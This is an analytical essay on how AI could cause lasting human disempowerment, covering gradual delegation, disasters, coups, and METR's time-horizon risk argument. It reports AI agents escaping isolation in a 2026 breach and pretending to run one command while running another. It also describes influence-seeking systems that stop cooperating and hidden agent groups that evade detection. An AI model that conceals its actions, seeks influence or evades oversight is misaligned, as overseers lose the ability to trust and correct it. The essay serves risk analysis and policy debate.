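Survivors' skills may matter most. Rodriguez describes how the more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did, even though they carried plenty of equipment. There is some reason for hope, because the skills that modern city dwellers lack are common elsewhere. Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. They could teach others, and survivors could live on leftover supplies in the meantime. According to Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez also emphasises the value of preserving knowledge and resources in advance, which would make this kind of attack even harder.

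Survivors would be less certain to rebuild an industrial economy than to stay alive. People have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, so industrialising again might be harder. Rodriguez leaves indefinite stagnation to separate work. Still, people went from the first farms to the first steam engines in roughly ten thousand years, so a delay of several centuries would be terrible but not permanent. A permanent failure to recover would be a borderline case of disempowerment, because people would have very little influence over their long-term future, but nobody else would control it.

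### Whether somebody still has to do the work

A defender of the original claim can reply that most of these examples just pass the long campaign to somebody else. After a coup, the rulers and their police have to deal with each new revolt. A corrupted model depends on its successors to keep the corruption hidden, and an AI that released a plague would have to find the survivors itself or rely on something else to kill them. On this view, lasting disempowerment still takes sustained adaptive action, even if the AI that started it has stopped.

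This reply is sound but incomplete. It has practical value because opponents can attack a permanent outcome if it depends on someone's continued effort. They can divide a ruling faction, retrain a model, or cut power to the machines that enforce a regime's orders.

The reply fails when the harm can last without anyone pursuing an aim. If a gas stays in the atmosphere for a thousand years, people can't end the harm by disrupting plans, deterring an adversary or waiting for one to give up. Mirror bacteria could evolve, so they might adapt to countermeasures in a loose sense, but not as part of a deliberate campaign. Extinction is permanent even without a continuing process. In these cases all the planning comes before the harm, and other people may already have done it.

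The reply also fails for a more ordinary reason. The claim is about how much autonomy an AI needs, so pointing out that humans could supply the persistence does not defend it. If a faction takes power because an AI disabled the phones for six hours, the AI has helped to cause something that may be permanent without acting for longer than six hours. A test of whether that model could govern a country would not detect this danger.

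This second problem is likely to arise sooner, because there are already people who want to seize power, while nobody has yet made mirror bacteria. A human regime would probably need highly autonomous AI to last forever, but it wouldn't have to be the AI that helped with the coup. The rulers could hold on by ordinary means for ten or twenty years, until somebody built a system that could keep them in power.

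## Losing control through delegation, without any long-running AI agent

People could also lose control for good by handing their work and decisions to AI systems a little at a time, until they could no longer take them back. This passive loss of control would not require a coup, a disaster or anyone who wanted that result. Each AI system could be doing a short job that somebody had authorised, so none would have to pursue an aim for long or overcome resistance.

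### Why institutions need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and again in *Position*, a version for the machine-learning conference ICML. They start from the premise that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A company needs workers and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to keep these people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even if nobody in charge cares about them.

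AI could remove that need in the economy by doing most jobs better and more cheaply than people. A company that kept human staff would then lose customers to one that didn't. People would lose their wages and their say in decisions they used to make at work, such as whom to hire or which supplier to trust.

Cultural ideas that stop people from working or raising children have tended to die out, because the groups that adopted them became poorer or smaller. Once AI does the work and produces most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could also spread without weakening the economy that spreads it. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, is one of the paper's main critics, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he calls this a great point.

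A government could replace its officials with AI and fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits. It would then have less reason to listen to citizens, and less to fear from a revolt if it also automated its security forces.

These losses would reinforce one another. Today, people can often use power in one area to correct a problem in another. Underpaid miners can vote for a minimum wage, and readers can pay for a newspaper that exposes a corrupt minister. But people without incomes can't fund newspapers or campaigns, and a public that sees human decisions as slow and unfair won't demand laws to protect them. *Position* warns that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

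### A state that no longer lives off wages

A hypothetical country has an economy of $1,000 billion a year. Wages make up $600 billion, which the government taxes at 30%, and profits make up $400 billion, which it taxes at 20%. It collects $180 billion from wages and $80 billion from profits, so wages supply 69% of its revenue. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose $90 billion, or 35% of its revenue, before counting the tax lost on profits.

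Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The economy has doubled to $2,000 billion, but wages have fallen to $200 billion. At the same tax rates, the government collects $60 billion from wages and $360 billion from profits. Its revenue has risen by 62%, but only 14% of it now comes from wages. The same strike would cost the government $30 billion, or 7% of its revenue.

The government also has less reason to invest in people. Training that raised a worker's pay by $10,000 a year used to bring in $3,000 a year in tax, but it brings in nothing if AI does the job. The government can easily afford to support everyone and may well do so, but it no longer has to.

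There is some evidence, though weak, that governments look after people they don't need. Pensioners can't usefully strike, yet democracies usually treat them well because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, while several other oil-rich states have never been democracies, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of money if they come first. The evidence is weak because no modern state, including Norway, has yet been able to do without all of its workers, soldiers and officials.

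### An earlier version of the argument

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described a similar scenario in *What failure looks like* in 2019. In the first half of the post, he argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure and badly for those that aren't. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. AI would make people much better at reaching measurable goals, so society would increasingly pursue those instead of what people really wanted.

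For example, a city might pay for an AI system that reduces reported burglaries. The system finds that a longer reporting form works, because fewer victims finish it. The council notices and starts to survey residents about their safety, and the next system finds ways to make them feel safer without catching any burglars. Christiano expects people to keep up with such problems for a while by improving the measures, until the arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct. They then need AI to correct it, which raises the same problem again.

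In this scenario, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and much of what happened would look like ordinary lobbying or bad management.

The two accounts differ mainly in whether anything has to go wrong with the AI. Christiano's systems pursue targets that only resemble what people want. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the systems could do exactly what their users ask, and people would still lose influence because institutions no longer needed them.

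### A long process made of short tasks

In a hypothetical benefits office, AI decides claims that would each take a trained person 40 minutes. It handles 5,000 claims a day and starts each one with no memory of earlier claims. Every three months, another AI adjusts the rules to reduce costs and complaints, a task that would take a person three hours. The office stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year. After 20 years, the AI has decided about 25 million claims, and only 12% of the original staff remain.

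By then the office would struggle to manage without AI, although no AI has done a task longer than three hours. The process has lasted 20 years because the office kept assigning tasks. People can keep giving an AI system jobs for years even if a limit on its time horizon restricts what it can do in each one.

A sustained process does not require a sustained agent, meaning one that pursues an aim over a long period. It needs only incentives that stay much the same. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction by classing gradual loss of control as a risk that comes from many AI systems, with no single agent or defining event.

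Such a process can get around obstacles without anyone planning it. If one city requires a person to approve every decision, some companies will move to the next city, and the first may relax its rule to win them back. Thousands of separate business decisions could have much the same effect as a deliberate campaign. People who wanted to stop the process couldn't do so by arresting a leader or shutting down a server. But nobody would be trying to outwit them, so a well-designed law might work better than it would against a hostile AI.

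### What the AI would have to be able to do

The process does require very capable AI. To take away people's leverage, AI has to replace them in most of the work that institutions depend on, including physical work, which needs robots. It also has to be more reliable than the 50% success rate usually used to measure time horizons, which would be useless in a benefits office. If the office makes 5,000 decisions a day, even a 1% error rate would mean 50 wrong decisions a day.

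Many jobs also can't be split into short tasks. A hospital director might spend three years merging two departments, dealing with the same wary surgeons throughout. If AI can't do work like that, institutions will still need people to do it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in people's everyday use of language models, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. One manager with 200 AI assistants could replace 50 colleagues by doing all the long-term planning and giving the assistants an hour's work at a time. Most people could therefore lose their leverage before any AI can run a three-year project.

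The managers, however, would keep their power. If AI does only short tasks, the likely result is that a small group of people gains power over everyone else. For the managers to lose power too, AI would probably have to do the long projects as well. Those projects still wouldn't amount to a campaign to hold power, because each could have a human client and an end date.

### Could people reverse course?

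One objection is that people would notice they were losing control and vote for something different. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and that powerful AI would help them respond much better than they could today. A coup or an AI takeover could be too far advanced to stop by the time anyone noticed, so Davidson would rather work on those dangers first.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios wrongly treat society as passive, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. Jedlička directs this criticism at both Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose scenario has many smaller harms accumulating until society collapses. But technological upheaval has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm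 workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Recent resistance to AI includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data, and strikes in creative industries. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier generations were.

Jedlička also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Some countries might therefore delegate much less to AI than others, which makes a global loss of control less likely.

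This is a good criticism of any scenario in which nobody fights back. But, as Jedlička acknowledges, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike also works only while an employer needs the strikers. American screenwriters could demand rules on AI in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see.

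*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice before people had given up their authority. It suggests tracking the change with long-term studies, but researchers would first need to define clearly what they were measuring.

Competition between countries would also make it harder to turn back. Christiano expects that some states might slow down sharply but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. If two equal economies grew at 2% and 6% a year, the slower one would be less than half the size of the other after 20 years. Voters might accept that loss, particularly if other countries agreed by treaty to slow down too, but they might not if they expected the richer country to invade.

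As long as people can make that choice, they have only delegated their power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they can preserve the choice by keeping the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In the benefits office, the government still has the right to decide after 20 years, but it has almost nobody left to take over the work.

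### Would aligned AI warn people?

Davidson mainly criticizes the paper for not explaining how everyone could lose power if AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what their users want. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and countries. With truthful, superintelligent assistants, those people would learn that they were heading for disaster, and the group would be small enough to agree on a way out.

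Kulveit replied that it depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, while the officials nominally in charge approve whatever it proposes. Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today's king has no real say over the authority.

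Another commenter pointed out that British kings fought to keep their power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what happened to those who resisted. People with formal power usually notice when somebody is taking it away, and they often fight back, so on this point the history supports Davidson better than Kulveit.

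Leaders might also carry on despite the warning. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that a leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for an AI takeover afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who would need to keep up in the meantime. Leaders today also often choose bad advisers when better ones are available. Davidson thinks so few people could cooperate fairly easily, since they would deal with one another repeatedly. The co-author replied that they might still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

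Davidson also argues that if wages disappear, the income will go to the people who own capital, and that if AI systems earned anything, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Kulveit answers that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people would rely on the state for more than they do now. A co-author adds that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

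Davidson's rough guess is that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Davidson had spent a couple of days with the paper, but the reasoning is persuasive, because it is much easier to see how most people could lose influence than how the owners of AI companies could.

Permanent rule by a few hundred owners would still be lasting disempowerment, even if they had never tried to seize power. Davidson notes that markets and politics could concentrate power in their hands without a coup. This case therefore still counts against the claim that lasting disempowerment requires a long-running AI agent.

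### What would make the loss permanent

The hardest objection to answer is that loss of control through delegation may not become permanent without AI agents that have their own aims. As with an AI regime's hold on power, the loss can be permanent only if the chance of reversing it shrinks fast enough, so something must keep making reversal less likely.

Losing skills probably isn't enough to make human disempowerment last. The government could train new benefits officers in a few years if it still had the textbooks and wanted to. Dependence is a more serious obstacle to regaining control, because switching off the systems that grow food and run hospitals could kill many people. But a society could replace those systems over several decades if nobody stopped it.

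Jedlička expects people whose jobs and wealth depend on AI to form a bloc of "AI-loyalists". They could block reform for a long time, as other industries have done, but their children might think differently.

AI systems themselves could be a more durable obstacle. Christiano told AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, mostly AI systems, would oppose this. His argument assumes that the systems have preferences about who is in charge.

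The second half of *What failure looks like* explains how AI systems might come to seek influence. Training rewards systems that perform well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get it, so developers could end up with such systems unintentionally. The systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. They would then stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. Humans might also lose control without a disaster, for example if generals gave an order and the automated army ignored it.

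*Paths to failure*, a 2023 post from the research programme AI Safety Camp, goes further and argues that a world run by many competing AI systems is unstable, because some will improve faster than others until one dominates. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems can keep improving themselves without limit, and on a comparison with how humans displaced their closest relatives. This outcome is possible, but the post doesn't show that it is the usual one.

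Davidson makes a related argument about systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Losing control to them would take years, during which millions of AI researchers could be working on alignment. Either the researchers would improve alignment until the problem disappeared, or the systems would prove misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and the danger would then be an ordinary AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario depends on the systems staying slightly misaligned without seeking power, which might not happen.

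The critics are probably right that delegation alone would leave people some way to regain control, at least for several generations. If AI systems with their own aims have to remove that option, then lasting disempowerment does require an AI to act against people at some point. But people would already have put these systems in charge of the army, the banks and the power stations. The systems would therefore need far less sustained adaptive action than an AI that had to take all of these by force and then hold them against people who still knew how to run them.

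## Whether a one-off disaster makes lasting disempowerment more or less likely

One-off large damage might make lasting disempowerment either less likely or more likely. If a disaster came early enough, a society might stop handing its banks and power stations over to AI. But the disaster could also leave people poorer, more divided and less able to resist disempowerment later. Anyone who estimates the two risks separately will miss these effects.

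Let d be the chance of a one-off disaster, a the chance of lasting disempowerment if the disaster happens, and b the chance if it doesn't. The total chance of lasting disempowerment is:

d × a + (1 − d) × b

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30%, and the chance of lasting disempowerment without one is 5%. If a disaster would protect people, reducing the chance of disempowerment to 3%, the overall chance is 4.4%, and preventing the disaster would raise it to 5%. If a disaster would instead weaken people, increasing the chance of disempowerment to 8%, the overall chance is 5.9%, and preventing the disaster would lower it to 5%.

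It would be hard to learn from experience whether a disaster makes lasting disempowerment more or less likely, because careless AI development makes both more likely. Suppose AI developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. Careless developers have a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and careful ones have a 10% chance. Without a disaster, the chance of lasting disempowerment is 20% if developers are careless and 2% if they are careful. A disaster lowers those chances to 12% and 1.2%. Lasting disempowerment would then occur in about 10.5% of cases with a disaster and 7.5% of cases without one. Someone comparing those two rates could conclude that disasters increase the risk, even though each disaster reduced it.

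### Accidents as warnings

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe several ways humanity might survive advanced AI. One is a worldwide ban on research that would make AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. They think such a ban faces serious obstacles because many decision-makers don't believe in the danger, companies and governments want the benefits of stronger AI, and each developer expects its rivals to carry on if it stops.

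An accident could persuade people who doubt that AI is dangerous. It could also help rivals agree on what to ban, because everyone would have seen which ability caused the harm. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely to have these effects if it is large, if an AI system clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have avoided it with a small change to the system. People will always be tempted to blame human error or assume that somebody can fix the fault.

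Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minor accident has a 90% chance of happening and a 1% chance of leading to a ban if it does. For a serious accident, both chances are 20%, and for an enormous one they are 2% and 80%. The overall chance of a ban would then be 0.9% from the minor accident, 4% from the serious one and 1.6% from the enormous one, so the serious accident would be the most likely route to a ban. Mid-sized accidents will matter most whenever small ones are easy to ignore and huge ones are rare.

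Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite nuclear power as one precedent. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, yet they write that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since. This is roughly right for plants on new sites, although two new reactors entered service at the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

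The accident was only one of the causes. American electricity companies had already been cancelling reactor orders for several years, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. They also finished dozens of reactors already under construction in 1979, and France kept building reactors throughout the 1980s. Three Mile Island therefore shows that an accident can speed up the decline of a struggling industry in one country, but stopping a booming industry in every country at once would be much harder.

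People also don't restrict technologies in proportion to the harm they do. The three philosophers acknowledge that air pollution kills millions of people a year and cars kill more than a million, but governments have banned neither cars nor most sources of pollution. They add that none of their successful examples has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years, the sort of period they have in mind for a ban on dangerous AI.

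Even a restriction that lasted only ten years could be useful if researchers used the time to learn how to control more powerful systems. It would achieve much less if developers resumed afterward with the same methods.

### Disasters that leave people weaker

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives reasons to expect the opposite effect. Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until one more causes a collapse it can't recover from.

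Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, criminals break into household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments ignore instructions, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

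Disruptions accumulate when a society doesn't fully recover between them. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 20 in each disruption, regains 4 a year up to its original 100, and can't recover once it falls below 40. If the disruptions come five or more years apart, it recovers fully each time. If they come every three years, it regains only 12 points between them, so each one leaves it 8 points lower than the last did. The seventh disruption, 18 years after the first, is no bigger than the others, but it leaves the society with 32 points, too few to recover.

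But people also learn, and if they learned enough from each shock to make the next one a fifth less damaging, the same society would never fall below about 75 points. The optimistic and pessimistic accounts therefore disagree largely about whether people learn faster than the shocks weaken society, and the answer may depend on the kind of disaster. Companies can learn a lot from a faulty software update, but it is less obvious how a country would learn to overcome widespread distrust, since people would have to trust whoever was teaching them.

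Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. Such connections are a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and loans. Rodriguez's estimates for much worse disasters also suggest that the survivors would probably rebuild.

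The accumulative path is more worrying when combined with another route to disempowerment, because a weakened society can be easier to take over even if it hasn't collapsed. After several bad blackouts, an army faction would find it easier to justify emergency rule, and a government short of money and staff might hand its remaining work to AI sooner. The disasters could remove the people and institutions that would have prevented a permanent loss of control, though they wouldn't make the loss permanent by themselves.

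### The state of vulnerability

Apollo Research's work on loss of control suggests that the two outcomes also share a precondition, which Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. People can create this state by connecting AI to power grids and armed forces, or an AI can create it by gaining access nobody meant it to have.

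Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a disaster, so solving misalignment would not be enough to prevent one. A perfectly aligned system running a power grid could still fail in a way nobody had foreseen.

Stix and colleagues think that society will probably become vulnerable, because businesses and governments will keep finding reasons to give AI more access. They also think that a trigger will almost certainly come eventually. As with an AI regime's hold on power, this assumes that the annual chance doesn't fall quickly. Even if they are right, the outcome they predict could be damage that people can contain with great difficulty, so it might be a terrible accident and not the end of human control.

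How people respond to that accident matters more than the accident itself. Withdrawing the permissions that made it possible also makes them safer from a takeover, while repairing only the particular fault leaves them just as vulnerable. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that it is a mistake to concentrate on the event that set off an accident. Investigators should instead ask how the organisation let its controls deteriorate, and set up regular audits to find other weaknesses before they cause harm.

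A disaster could lead organisations to give AI more access. After a wave of automated cyberattacks, a hospital might reasonably decide that only an AI could respond fast enough, and let it disconnect any machine in the building. But if thousands of organisations did the same with the same model, one malfunction could affect all of them.

### What followed the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on July 21, 2026. The aftermath shows how governments reacted to a widely publicised warning, but the known damage was too small to show how they would react to a real disaster.

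Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut the systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

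The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Most of the agents in July were copies of an unreleased model, and they were taking a test. The main problem was that OpenAI had failed to isolate the agents or to notice in time what they were doing, not that it lacked a kill switch. It appears to have been able to stop most of them.

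On the same day, six House members also introduced a bill that would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In September, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called the incident a "warning shot" and asked AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outsiders checking that they kept to it. The legislators explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, as quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

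In the Senate, Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Hawley also had a safety bill, John Kennedy had another kill switch bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. As of mid-September, none of these three proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). House committees passed 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) reported that none had reached the full House.

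Stronger proposals came in the autumn. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills of early December, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. These two powers address a hidden takeover inside a company much more directly than a kill switch does.

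None of these bills had become law by early December, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. The binding measures came from California, where Governor Newsom signed two bills by mid-September. One gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and the other requires a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the incident may have helped them pass but can't have inspired them.

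President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on September 29 that is more than a proposal but not a law. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and that companies face no penalty for missing the dates.

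It is hard to say how much of this the incident caused. Senator Mark Warner had proposed government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's disclosure. LaCasse reports that a separate bipartisan Senate effort was mainly a response to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. OpenAI was also lobbying for mandatory national rules by September. The incident probably drew attention to existing ideas and made them easier to support.

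This is about what one would expect from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's criteria. AI agents clearly caused the breach, but the harm was limited, and critics such as Heidy Khlaaf argued that basic engineering would have prevented it. Four months is also a short time for a legislature, and the bills had become much more ambitious since July. Still, speed matters, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which means July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. On Cotra's estimate, a hidden group of agents could be running inside an AI company by about February 2027.

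A warning can also lead to a law that is too weak and makes a better one harder to pass. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in October could do this by closing a rare opportunity for serious regulation. The worry is reasonable, although early laws sometimes make later ones easier to pass by creating an agency with staff and experience.

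### Warnings that nobody sees

Accidents can serve as warnings only if people find out about them. Cotra described the July incident as a major warning that might be the last, because future groups of agents could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem instead of fixing it.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. These early attempts at concealment were small and fairly obvious, but a more thorough version would be hard to detect, even for people reading the transcripts.

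The better AI agents are at concealment, the less reassuring a year without incidents would be. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a hidden group of agents exists. If such a group had an 80% chance of giving itself away within a year, a year without incidents would reduce our estimate to about 8%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate would fall only to about 26%. Developers who punish the misbehaviour they catch during training might make this problem worse by teaching models to avoid getting caught.

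One-off damage is usually much harder to hide. Everyone notices a blackout, though investigators may not be able to tell that an AI caused it. People may therefore learn little from the most visible accidents about the route to disempowerment that worries Cotra most. A blackout caused by criminals using AI would probably lead to better security for power grids, but that wouldn't help anyone find unauthorised agents inside an AI company. Better grid security would do even less to address gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anything breaking.

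### Which outcome to put first

People who give priority to permanent loss usually begin with how it differs from other disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference in badness between a war that killed 99% of people and one that killed everyone would be much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and might have descendants for millions of years. Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". People can't learn from making such a mistake, so on this view they should work to prevent it even if it is unlikely and ordinary accidents are far more common.

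The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prioritise resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative and favour policies that would help across many possible futures, such as stronger defences against the attacks that AI makes easier. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that would create single points of failure, such as one company's model running most of the world's defences.

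Rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute this view, because Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how quickly institutions adopt it. The July incident is harder to reconcile with their view, because it happened inside a leading developer, before any customer had adopted the model, and the ordinary precautions their argument relies on were missing.

The two sides disagree most about restrictions. Someone who fears a takeover may want a small number of closely supervised developers, while someone who fears fragility or a coup may see that arrangement as the danger. An official with the power to shut down any AI system could stop a rogue model, but could also disable a political opponent's defences. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with separate bodies that watch for accumulating damage in particular sectors, and wants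 researchers to give accumulative risks as much attention as failures of superintelligence. The combination seems sensible, but how much attention each path deserves depends on how likely it is and how much research could do about it, so the existence of two paths doesn't by itself justify equal attention.

These priorities also depend on whether a disaster would make lasting disempowerment more or less likely. In the example where a disaster raises the chance of lasting disempowerment from 5% to 8%, reducing the chance of disaster by ten percentage points would also reduce the chance of lasting disempowerment by 0.3 points. Someone who cared only about lasting disempowerment might then find that protecting power grids was a good use of money. If a disaster instead lowered the chance from 5% to 3%, the same work would raise the chance of lasting disempowerment by 0.2 points.

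The chance that a disaster would bring political benefits doesn't justify letting accidents happen, because the deaths and losses would be certain and the benefits might never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that people who hope for a ban should be ready to make use of accidents, whereas people who rely on oversight should try very hard to prevent them. But they also suggest that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. A company that reports a near miss can give the public much of the warning without the casualties, which is valuable whether one worries more about one-off disasters or about permanent loss of control.

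## What a short time horizon can and cannot rule out

Companies and governments have to judge whether a model is dangerous before it causes an accident, and its time horizon is one thing they can measure in advance. Horizon-based reassurance is the argument that an AI cannot cause a catastrophe because its horizon is shorter than a catastrophe would require. The best-documented version is METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI coding model in the earlier worked example. The argument was careful, but its conclusion was much narrower than a claim that the model cannot cause a catastrophe.

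### METR's argument

METR started with two abilities it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, compared with researchers without AI help. The other is rogue replication, described earlier. If AI systems have neither ability, METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low, though it accepts that other routes may exist.

The model's measured horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. But a model can be dangerous inside a company before any customer uses it, so METR also considered what OpenAI might build in the next six months. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in-house 60 days earlier. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes.

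METR judged that most other ways of extending the trend would give a horizon below 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour horizon was too short for either precursor. A model with that horizon would fail at least half the time at tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game based on playing it. It would probably fail more than a fifth of the time at tasks that take a day.

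A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision. Someone who needs more than six minutes to check code that would have taken an hour to write can't work ten times as fast, however quick the AI is. METR thought rogue replication was even less likely, since agents would also have to evade the police.

METR also treated its test results as an upper limit on what agents can do in practice. In early 2025, when models already had horizons of about an hour, its study of experienced open-source developers found that AI improved their productivity little or not at all, even on short tasks. METR therefore concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low, provided progress stayed on trend.

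The 20 hours was the upper limit of the forecast, and METR didn't name a horizon at which either precursor would become likely. A model that passes 20 hours is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but this argument no longer applies to it.

The margin was also fairly thin, since 20 hours is only one and a half times the projected figure. The systematic error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered could have raised the projection to about 31 hours, though METR might then have needed to move its ceiling too. The tests could barely measure a horizon of 20 hours. METR checked the tests' range by scoring a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that seemed faulty.

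### What METR left out

METR did not assess the model's alignment, or the risks from misuse, persuasion, widespread use in society, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also left out most kinds of sabotage inside AI companies, because a convincing assessment would have needed much closer cooperation from OpenAI. It warned that undetected sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent.

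These exclusions cover nearly all one-off damage, passive loss of control, and most of the ways an AI could help with a coup. The conclusion therefore applies only to active takeover by two routes, using one company's models, for six months. Even this conclusion relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including that OpenAI had not trained the model in ways that would encourage it to hide relevant information.

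### Counting the labour in a catastrophe

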